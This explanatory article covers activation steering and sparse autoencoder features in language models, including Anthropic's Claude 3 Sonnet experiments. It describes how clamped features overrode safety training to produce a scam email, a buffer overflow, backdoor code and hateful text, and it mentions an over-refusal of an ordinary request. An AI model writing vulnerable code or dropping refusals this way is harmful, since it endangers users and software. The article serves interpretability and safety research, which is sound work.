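# Steering safety-trained language models through safety-relevant features: insecure code and the loss of refusals

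## What does it mean to steer a model through its features?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. Chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further, partly to decline harmful requests. Steering means changing the numbers inside such a model while it runs, along a direction that corresponds to a concept, to make that concept more or less prominent in the model's output. Researchers have used steering to switch a model's output language and to make a model flatter its user. They have also used it to make safety-trained models write insecure code and answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

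### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list for it. An *activation* is the list a model computes at one layer for one token.

Later layers build on earlier ones by addition. In the picture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, each token has a *residual stream*, a running sum of its initial list and everything the layers have added since. A layer reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out the information that a layer also fetches from earlier tokens, the step is

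$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{layer}(x)$$

The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer adds to these numbers, and steering works because what is added stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A researcher can add a list of numbers to the stream at a middle layer, just as the layer itself does, and every later layer then receives the altered sum.

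A single number in the residual stream need not mean anything by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would give a model that behaves identically. Looking for one number that represents French is therefore mostly hopeless, so researchers look for directions instead.

### Concepts as directions

An activation of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in that space. A *feature*, in this usage, is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a weighted sum,

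$$x = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + z_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature and $z_i$ is its strength on the current token.

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems assigned to words, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of embeddings solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test but under 30 per cent on a larger one. The survey also describes a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers who tried to read from a direction whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but they were right 99 per cent of the time when they tested whether the stone belonged to the player about to move. The model did have a direction, but for a slightly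 different concept from the one they first tried.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version is false because at least two language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so it does not justify assuming that a given concept has a direction in a given model. Steering only requires a direction for the concept being steered, and a researcher can test a candidate by pushing the model along it and seeing what the model writes. The survey's positive cases include an English-to-French direction in Meta's Llama 2.

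A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but a model that can discuss cathedrals, tax law and buffer overflows surely needs more concepts than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that very small networks can get around this limit. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When all the features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored extra ones at angles that were no longer right angles, which is called *superposition*. Superposition causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but the interference stays small if few features are active at once.

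Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose there are *m* features, of which at most *k* are active on any input, and that each must be readable by a simple weighted sum of the activation. They proved that a number of dimensions on the order of

$$k^2 \log m$$

is enough. The argument for this half is short. Pick directions so close to perpendicular that any two overlap by less than $\epsilon/k$; then the *k* active features together disturb any one reading by less than $\epsilon$. Because *m* enters only through its logarithm, squaring the number of features merely doubles the dimensions required. Having more features active at once is costlier, and the authors also proved that the roughly quadratic cost in *k* is unavoidable for readings of this simple kind.

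Their proof shows that the direction along which a model writes a feature can differ from the direction that best detects it. This matters for steering because a direction that detects French well may not be a good one for making the model produce French. Because of interference, a push along one direction also slightly disturbs the readings of many others, and a large push disturbs them more.

### Two ways to find a direction

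The older and simpler way is the *difference in means*. The researcher runs the model on *N* texts that show the concept, say French sentences $p_i$, and on *M* texts that lack it, say English sentences $q_j$, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x(p_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} x(q_j)$$

Whatever the two sets share cancels out, and what remains points from English towards French. The calculation takes little compute and can work with small sets; *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 examples on each side. But the researcher has to know in advance which concept to look for, collect labelled examples of it, and choose the layer.

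The two sets of examples should also differ only in the concept of interest. If all the French sentences came from cookbooks and all the English ones from newspapers, the resulting direction would partly represent cooking. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes this contamination to superposition combined with limited data. Using translations of the same sentences would help with French, but a concept like "harmful request" has no such neat pairing, because harmful and harmless requests usually differ in topic and wording as well.

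Even clean data do not guarantee a usable direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) examined 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering the same Llama 2 model succeeded on some of these sets and failed on others. Before averaging the differences within each pair of examples, Braun measured how well they agreed by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. Steering was more reliable when the differences agreed. If they scattered, averaging them still produced a direction, but it represented the behaviour poorly.

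The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts from the other end. Nobody names a concept. A small network learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, and researchers find out afterwards what the features stand for. It has two parts. The encoder gives each feature *i* a strength,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. Most strengths come out as exactly zero, and the short list of those that do not is the *sparse code*. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that code:

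$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make the following quantity small, averaged over very many activations:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Without the second term, the network could spread every activation over thousands of features with no particular meaning.

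In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

Researchers usually take the decoder's $d_i$ as the feature's direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) explain in *Steering LLMs?* that this is because the encoder's weights detect the feature, so they also contain whatever helps distinguish it from others, while the decoder's weights produce it. This is a practical example of the gap between reading and writing in Garg and colleagues' proof.

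Training an SAE doesn't require labelled examples, but it takes a long training run, and afterwards a person or another language model has to work out what the features mean from the texts that activate them. The concept a researcher wants may not have its own feature.

It is not settled whether SAE features or differences in means steer better. When Templeton and colleagues built directions by subtraction from the same handful of examples they had used to identify SAE features, most of those directions failed to steer the model even where the features succeeded. But that test used very little data, and the difference in means improves with more. SAEs at first scored below simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen brought SAEs close to a light form of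 retraining by using labelled data to pick the features, although part of the original appeal of SAEs was that they didn't need labels. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) finds no clear advantage for SAEs in comparable settings. The difference in means seems the sensible default for a known concept with good examples. An SAE is worth the extra work when it finds a concept that nobody had thought to look for.

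### Adding, ablation and clamping

With a direction in hand there are three usual things to do with it. Take a model with only two dimensions, in which the unit direction for "French" is $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a token whose activation is $x = (3, 1)$. The component of the activation along the direction, which is the amount of French in it, is

$$\hat{r} \cdot x = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$$

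*Adding* moves the activation a chosen distance along the direction. Adding twice the direction gives

$$(3, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)$$

and raises the French component from 2.6 to 4.6. Every token gets the same push, whether the text was French already or had nothing French about it. Subtracting works the same way and makes the concept weaker.

*Ablation* removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

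$$x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} = (3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08)$$

The French component is now zero, and everything at right angles to it is unchanged. Ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, because it removes however much of the component was there. Ablating a direction tests whether the model relies on it for a behaviour, while adding the direction tests whether it is enough to trigger that behaviour.

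*Clamping* belongs to SAEs and holds a feature at a fixed value *c* whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that the reconstruction leaves over, changed one feature's strength in the reconstruction, and put the error back as it was. Since everything else cancels, the whole procedure comes down to

$$x' = x + (c - f(x))\, d$$

where *f(x)* is the strength that the encoder found and *d* is the feature's direction. Suppose the encoder finds 2.6 units of French in the example, and the researcher clamps the feature at 5. The model then receives an extra 2.4 units, and the activation becomes (4.44, 2.92). A token with no French in it would receive all 5. Clamping at zero would give (1.44, -1.08), the same as ablation, but only because the encoder here happens to find exactly the component along the direction. A real encoder has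 its own weights and ignores weak signals, so a feature clamped at zero can leave some of its direction behind.

*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing language-specific SAE features in a multilingual model shifted the language of its output while preserving the meaning. Any such intervention has no visible effect if it is too weak, and Braun notes that a strong one can degrade the text. In earlier work that he reviews, the effect also varied between inputs, and on some inputs steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

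Steering a model through its features requires access to its internal activations. Someone who uses an assistant through a chat window can only send and receive text, and no message lets them set an activation to a value they choose. The company that runs the model can do so, and so can anyone who downloads an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine how each layer computes) are public.

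### Safety training, and how researchers count refusals

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Safety training* comes after pretraining and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts the parameters until the model imitates example answers, including refusals. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts them to make the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred when comparing several. Both methods change the parameters permanently, while steering changes only the activations during a single run.

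Researchers test whether steering has weakened a model's refusals by giving it harmful requests and reporting the *harmful compliance rate*, the share that it answers instead of refusing. Many papers call this the attack success rate. Researchers may also count *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Both measures require sorting thousands of responses into refusals and answers.

The quick way to detect refusals is to search responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and noted that it does not check whether a response is harmful or even coherent. An apology followed by full instructions counts as a refusal, while a refusal in unusual words counts as compliance. Gibberish also counts as compliance, and because heavy steering can produce gibberish,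 this method can count steering as successful when it has only made the model incoherent.

Arditi and colleagues therefore added a second score from a judge model, a language model trained to label responses as safe or unsafe. Judge models assess content, and they often agree well with people. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the main judge matched the human consensus on 94.8 per cent of 97 responses. In all five errors, it labelled as compliant a response that both human raters had considered safe. The raters agreed with each other on compliance only 89 per cent of the time, so some of the difficulty lies in the responses themselves, and partial refusals are a likely cause. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a judge of over-refusal agreed with a human annotator on 248 of 250 responses, and both disagreements were over whether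 a refusal was partial or complete.

A highly accurate judge can produce compliance rates that are not comparable between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine two models that each comply with half of the harmful requests, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The measured rates can still be 60 per cent for one model and 46 per cent for the other. The first model's rate is 60 per cent if the judge flags 90 per cent of its harmful responses and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its safe ones, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6. The second model's rate is 46 per cent if those figures are 76 and 16 per cent.

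The test requests can also be misleading. Among 160 supposedly harmful prompts in one published test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence, which a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy. A study that counts the best of many responses will also report far higher success rates than one that takes a single response, because a request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

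These problems affect the ranking of models less than the compliance rates themselves. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared phrase matching with a judge model on 38,947 responses from 79 models. Phrase matching gave higher compliance rates, but the two methods ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The safest use of a harmful compliance rate is therefore to compare the same model with and without steering, on the same requests and with the same judge. Even then, the judge may make different errors on steered text, which can be odd in ways that ordinary responses are not. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method.

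## How did one feature make Claude 3 Sonnet write unsafe code?

The idea of steering a safety-trained model into writing insecure code goes back to a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic published on 21 May 2024 and posted to arXiv in May 2026. Until then, researchers had mostly tried SAEs on small models, and Anthropic's previous study had used a one-layer model. To test whether the method would work on a commercial model, Templeton and colleagues used the version of Sonnet that customers were using at the time, with its safety training in place. One feature they found is active on security vulnerabilities in code. When they clamped it to a high value, Sonnet wrote a program with a vulnerability.

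### Finding the feature

The team trained its dictionaries on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer, partly because this took less compute and partly because they expected to find abstract concepts there. Alongside the dictionary of 34 million features, they trained two smaller ones, of about 1 million and 4 million. A larger dictionary can hold rarer concepts, but 65 per cent of the features in the largest one were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the smallest. The largest dictionary was also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all.

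The unsafe-code feature came from the smallest dictionary, which had a million features, too many to read through. The team usually searched for features by giving Sonnet a text on the topic and checking which ones were most active. For unsafe code, they instead fitted a linear classifier to a small set of programs labelled secure or vulnerable, adapted from an earlier study of models trained to deceive. The classifier multiplies each feature's strength by a learned weight, adds up the results and labels the program vulnerable if the total is high enough. A feature with a large weight helps to tell the two kinds of program apart.

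The feature also responds to prose about vulnerabilities and to images of people bypassing security measures, even though the team trained the dictionary only on text. It seems to represent something more general than a few specific mistakes in C.

### What the steered model wrote

When the team clamped the feature to five times the highest value they had observed, Sonnet wrote a short C program that copies a greeting into newly reserved memory but reserves one byte too few.

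C stores a text as one byte per letter, followed by a zero byte that marks the end. The word "Hello" has five letters but needs six bytes:

| Byte | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | H | e | l | l | o | end marker |

For a five-letter text, the C function `strlen` returns 5 because it counts only the letters. `strcpy`, which copies the text, also copies the end marker, so it writes six bytes. A programmer therefore has to reserve one byte more than the measured length. Unsteered Sonnet did so, but steered Sonnet left out the extra byte, so the sixth byte lands just outside the reserved memory. This is a buffer overflow. It may do nothing, or it may corrupt whatever sits next in memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

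The steered program also never freed the memory. This hardly matters in a program that exits immediately, but a server that does it with every request will eventually run out of memory. The steered version left out the line break after the greeting too, which has nothing to do with security. It is hard to tell from one example whether the feature made Sonnet write insecure code in particular or just careless code.

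The same dictionary contained a code-error feature, and the team tested more thoroughly what this one responds to. It was active on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in a request for walking directions. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The team then showed Sonnet a correct function for adding two numbers and a call to add 1 and 2. With the feature clamped to three times its maximum, Sonnet continued with an error message. When the team showed it a misspelt version of the function and clamped the feature to a negative value, Sonnet gave the answer the correct code would have produced. In one variant it rewrote the function without the misspelling, though this depended on the details of the prompt. The feature mainly affects what Sonnet predicts code will do, rather than whether it writes bad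 code.

A third feature, from the largest dictionary, is active on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's security. It also responds to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. When the team clamped it, Sonnet wrote code that opened a network port and sent the user's input to it. The code had helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`, so a reviewer would have spotted the backdoor immediately, while the missing byte is much easier to overlook.

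### Refusals and hatred

Two of the team's findings concern refusals. The first involves a feature that is active on scam emails. Unsteered Sonnet refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, because it could be fraud. When the team clamped the feature well above its maximum, Sonnet wrote the email in the style of a scam. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says that the feature overcame Sonnet's harmlessness training, and suggests that the feature normally helps the model recognise scams and warn people about them.

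The example is weaker than the summary suggests. People often have honest reasons to ask for money, so the original refusal looks like over-refusal. Still, the steered email was recognisably a scam, so clamping the feature changed what Sonnet wrote as well as whether it answered.

The second finding comes from looking inside a refusal without steering it. The team gave Sonnet a question about making an illegal drug, to which its answer began "I cannot", and asked which features had contributed most to the word "cannot". They used a quick estimate called attribution:

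$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

$f_i(x)$ and $d_i$ are the strength and direction of feature *i*. *g* measures how small changes to the activation would change the model's score for "cannot" compared with other tokens. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active and its direction pushes the model towards "cannot". The highest-scoring feature was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

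Attribution only approximates the effect of removing a feature. On two unrelated prompts, Templeton and colleagues compared it with the effect of switching features off one at a time, and the correlation was about 0.8. A feature's strength alone had a correlation of only 0.12 with that effect, so attribution is a much better guide. But the attribution result for this feature comes from one refusal of one question, so it doesn't show whether the feature contributes to refusals in general.

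Clamping a feature related to hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum made Sonnet alternate between racist abuse and attacks on itself for having written it, including the statement that it should be "eliminated from the internet". *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls this unnerving and suggests that it reflects some kind of internal conflict. A more mundane explanation is that safety training teaches a model to condemn abuse, so abuse already on the page makes condemnation a likely continuation. The condemnation is hateful too because the clamp is still pushing every token towards hatred. The paper reports no experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

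### How much the demonstrations show

For each of these features, the study prints a steered output, usually beside an unsteered one, but gives no rates. It doesn't show how often the unsafe-code feature produces a vulnerability, in which languages, or whether it would do so in a program longer than a few lines. The researchers said they wanted to check that features have the effects their names suggest, and left a rigorous comparison with other steering methods to later work.

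The clamp also holds the feature far outside its normal range, at five times the maximum activation seen in the dictionary's training data. Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to leave the observed range to get interesting results. They mostly tried values between -10 and 10 times the maximum, and found that at around 100 times the model may repeat one token indefinitely. They suspect that large values are necessary because a concept normally activates several related features together, and they were changing only one. If that is right, the clamped feature was substituting for a whole group of features. The experiment then shows that a strong push along this direction can be enough to produce a vulnerability, but it provides little evidence about how Sonnet produces one without steering. Testing that would mean removing the feature and measuring whether vulnerabilities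 become rarer.

It is also possible that steering this strongly in any direction would spoil a C program. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a relevant control on small open-weight models, though with recipes and car repairs instead of code. When three features of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B were suppressed together, 7 of 72 answers collapsed into sentences full of placeholder words. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, although they reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third. The kind of damage therefore depended on the direction, which makes it more plausible that the direction mattered in Sonnet as well.

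Templeton and colleagues write that the mere existence of these features should not "update our views on how dangerous models are". Any model that learns from a wide range of text will pick up concepts like betrayal and insecure code, and there is a difference between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They are more interested in when the features activate. They also say they have not shown that any of the features are useful for safety. Anthropic adds that the work gave Sonnet no new capabilities and that anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards in much simpler ways.

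I think the first of these cautions is clearly right for code.

 A model that had no way of representing a buffer overflow could not warn a programmer about one.

### Do the names fit the features?

The team named its features mostly by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by another SAE researcher written soon after the study came out, objects to this practice. Its main example is the study's most famous feature, which is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge when clamped to ten times its maximum. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 texts that activated the feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. The strong activations matched well, but most activations are weak. The post estimates from the published chart that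 the name fits fewer than 10 per cent of the activations, and that the typical text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

How much this matters depends on the use. Clamping a feature to a high value sets it at the strong end of its range, where its name fits best, or beyond that range. An alarm that goes off whenever the code-error feature is active will give a great many false alarms, and raising its threshold will make it miss real errors. In the comments under the post, another researcher replied that weak activations also affect the model's predictions less than strong ones, so counting them all equally overstates the problem. That seems fair, but the researcher also acknowledged that weak activations have some effect, and nobody has explained what it is.

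The post also discusses whether a dictionary reliably contains a given feature. It matches only 7 of the 22 safety-relevant features that the study lists from the smallest dictionary to features listed from the largest. The features for the word "vulnerability" and for phishing attacks were among those without a match. But Anthropic listed only a selection of features, and a commenter was 80 per cent confident that searching the full dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing ones.

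A feature's name can be misleading even at high values. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose strongest examples were "as an AI" disclaimers. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about itself contained such a disclaimer. Moderate steering along the feature, instead of producing more disclaimers, made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and stronger steering removed the disclaimers altogether. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but a similar switch in Google's Gemma 2 did not have this problem. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a name taken from the strongest examples, and checked at a single steering strength, may describe only part of what a direction does. Templeton and colleagues checked the unsafe-code feature in much the same way.

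A feature that detects a concept may not make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of two Gemma 2 models on how well they match the words that activate them and on how much they raise the probability of related words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. One detected the word "primary" but, when strongly amplified, made the model output little except "school" repeatedly. Keeping only features with a high output score made steering two to three times as effective. Features from the middle layers, where Anthropic trained its dictionaries, tended to score low on both measures. A middle-layer feature for unsafe code could still have a strong effect, because the scores depend on individual words and unsafe code has no characteristic word. The low scores do mean researchers have to test what a middle-layer feature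 does rather than infer it from its name.

For code, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured the gap between predicting errors and correcting them. Directions that predict incorrect code achieved an F1 score of 0.821 (1 would mean that they caught every error and raised no false alarms). Steering towards correct code was much less successful, fixing 4.04 per cent of cases and corrupting 14.66 per cent. Given these results, Sonnet's repair of the misspelt function seems somewhat less impressive.

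### Off-target effects

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. It steered the model with each feature at a range of strengths and gave the model multiple-choice tests of knowledge and bias. Between -5 and 5 on the study's scale, the model kept most of its general knowledge, but outside that range its accuracy fell sharply. If the scale is the same as in the May study, the unsafe-code demonstration was at the edge of the usable range and the hatred demonstration was far beyond it.

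Within the range, many features did what their names suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from -5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent. But the same change also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while an immigration feature changed them by only 3.9 per cent. A feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 per cent, perhaps because it made the model focus on gender. It also raised the age-bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on texts about age. Two features, one for neutrality and one for balanced perspectives, were more useful and lowered bias in all nine categories of one test.

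Anthropic concluded that steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes. The study covered 29 features out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because it sampled ten answers per question. In a preliminary comparison, changing the prompt had similar side effects, so the problem may not be unique to steering. The features all concerned bias and politics, so the study didn't measure what else changes in Sonnet when someone clamps the unsafe-code feature.

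Researchers usually discover such side effects only after steering the model. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tried to predict them from simple statistics of each feature and partly succeeded, but the statistics that worked varied with the model and dictionary.

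## Do models recognise insecure code as they write it?

Clamping one feature made Claude 3 Sonnet write insecure code, but models also write plenty of it without steering. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, compared 32 models and found that newer ones write safer code, but all seven model families still produce working programs with security flaws. A model may write these flaws because it can't recognise them, or it may recognise them and write them anyway. In the second case, strengthening a direction the model already has could help more than teaching it about security.

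Suppose a web shop looks up customers by name in a database. The insecure way is to paste whatever the visitor typed straight into the query:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more query text, the database reads part of the input as instructions and may hand over every customer's record. Programmers call this SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents it by sending the input separately:

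```python
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

In the safe version, the database treats whatever replaces the question mark only as a name. Both versions work for ordinary customers, so both would pass a functional test. They differ by only a few tokens. *A steering vector for SQL injection vulnerabilities in phi 1*, an experiment on a small code model, counted "?" as a sign of a safe query and "+" as a sign of an unsafe one. Researchers can therefore look at a model's activations at the point where it introduces the flaw.

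### A direction for secure code

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, searched for a difference-in-means direction for code security in open-weight models with 7 to 16 billion parameters. They used over 400 pairs of snippets in each of Python, C++ and Java, with one vulnerable and one corrected snippet per pair. They put both snippets in one prompt, labelled A and B, and asked the model to choose between them, rather than running it on each snippet separately. They then appended each answer in turn and recorded the activation at the answer. The rest of the prompt was identical in both runs, so it cancelled when they subtracted the activations. They also shuffled the order so A was the secure snippet about half the time, which made the letters cancel too.

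In the middle layers of Llama 3.1, activations for secure and insecure answers formed separate clusters. About 50 pairs were enough to find the direction, and further pairs barely changed it.

The directions from different languages were largely similar. In the five models with reported comparisons, the cosine similarity was 0.85 to 0.95 between Python and C++, and 0.58 to 0.88 between Python and Java. Wendlinger and colleagues suspect that the Java examples brought in unrelated differences, because they were longer and the two versions of each differed by about 159 characters on average. The choice of examples mattered more in some models than in others. Three sets of Python examples gave directions with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95 in the middle of StarCoder2, a code model, but only 0.58 to 0.75 in Llama 3.1.

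The team also built a direction for functional correctness by introducing subtle bugs into working programs. Its cosine similarity with the security direction was 0.02 in Llama 3.1 and 0.09 in Llama 2, both general-purpose models, so the two directions were nearly unrelated. In the three code models, the similarity ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. A low similarity makes sense for flaws like SQL injection, where the insecure program still works correctly.

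### Does the model mark the flaw?

According to Wendlinger and colleagues, models are often aware of vulnerabilities while they generate them. They measured the cosine similarity between the security direction and the activation at each token. Secure choices should score higher than flaws. They illustrate the result with two versions of a password-hashing function, one secure and one using MD5, an old method that attackers can crack quickly. The three highest-scoring tokens were all in the secure version, while tokens in the MD5 version had strongly negative scores.

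This is a good example of what recognition might look like, but only one. The study doesn't report how many flaws the models marked this way or how often harmless tokens scored equally low, so it gives no figure to support the word "often".

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, measured recognition more systematically, although on code that the models read rather than wrote. Their main dataset contained 1,618 pairs of C programs from before and after real security fixes. They computed a vulnerability direction from some pairs and tested it on others, where the vulnerable version lay further along the direction in 87 to 88 per cent of pairs. But when they trained a classifier to label single programs as vulnerable or secure, its AUROC was at best 0.648. At that level, it would score a random vulnerable program above a random secure one about 65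 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The two results are compatible. For example, the secure and vulnerable versions of one program could lie at 2 and 3 along the direction, and those of another at 6 and 7. The vulnerable version is further along in both pairs, but no single cut-off separates the vulnerable versions from the secure ones. The models seem to represent which of two versions is riskier much better than whether a given program is safe.

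This weakens the claim that a model knows it is writing a flaw, because a model writing a program has no corrected version to compare it with. Wendlinger and colleagues derived their direction from prompts that showed both versions, so the clean separation they found may also depend on having something to compare. However, a model choosing between "?" and "+" is in a sense comparing two versions of the same program. Melo and colleagues caution that the direction from their own pairs may partly reflect the difference between code before and after an edit, whatever the edit was for.

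A model's activations are probably more useful for detecting a specific weakness, such as SQL injection, than for detecting insecure code in general. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of five weakness types on Python programs that Llama 3.1 had written itself. These classifiers labelled 71 to 87 per cent of programs correctly.

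Another approach is to ask the model. Sandoval (2026), in *The Format-Reliability Gap*, reports that a model which has just written a SQL injection will often name the flaw, explain it and fix it when asked directly. The earlier *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not accurately identify weaknesses in model-written code, and were worse at repairing their own code than other models' code. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* found that internal representations distinguished vulnerable code from secure code more accurately than standard prompting did, so a model's answer can leave out information that its activations contain. Asking also hints to the model that something may be wrong, a hint it doesn't have while writing.

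### What steering does to generated code

Wendlinger and colleagues tested whether changing the direction affects the code the model writes, or whether the direction only helps researchers to read the model. They used CodeGuard+, a benchmark from *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) with 91 prompts covering 34 types of weakness. Unit tests check whether each program works, and two static analysers, which inspect code without running it, look for security flaws. The team used the direction from the Python examples for every language. The figures are the percentage of outputs that were both correct and secure.

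| Model | Steered to secure | Unsteered | Steered to insecure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 60.3 | 52.8 | 47.3 |
| Mistral | 48.7 | 44.2 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 52.9 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| CodeLlama | 48.2 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| StarCoder2 | 46.4 | 45.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama 2 | 34.9 | 33.0 | 31.6 |

All six models scored higher when steered towards secure code, though StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. Steering Llama 3.1 along random directions of the same length left its score at 49.0, so its modest gain was not just the effect of disturbing the activations. In one example, Llama 3.1 completed a program that saves a share order to a database. It pasted the username into the query when steered towards insecure code and used placeholders when steered towards secure code.

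Stronger steering is not necessarily better. When the team tripled the steering strength, the share of Llama 3.1's distinct, compilable programs without detected flaws rose to 67.4 per cent, but the share of outputs that were both correct and secure fell to 48.4 per cent, slightly below the unsteered score. Fewer of the programs worked, and a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. The same thing happened without steering when the researchers put a comment about security before StarCoder2's prompts. About 82 per cent of its distinct, compilable programs passed the security checks, but only 20 per cent of its outputs worked, and many consisted entirely of comments.

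Constrained decoding, which uses handwritten rules to require safe functions and forbid unsafe ones, did better than steering, bringing Llama 3.1 to 59.2 per cent. Combining the two gave 61.6 per cent. But the rules only work if somebody has anticipated the flaw, whereas a single steering direction covered every prompt. On CWEval, a benchmark with over 100 tasks in five programming languages, steering raised Llama 3.1's score from 13.6 to 16.8 per cent.

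### Is it easier to steer towards vulnerable code?

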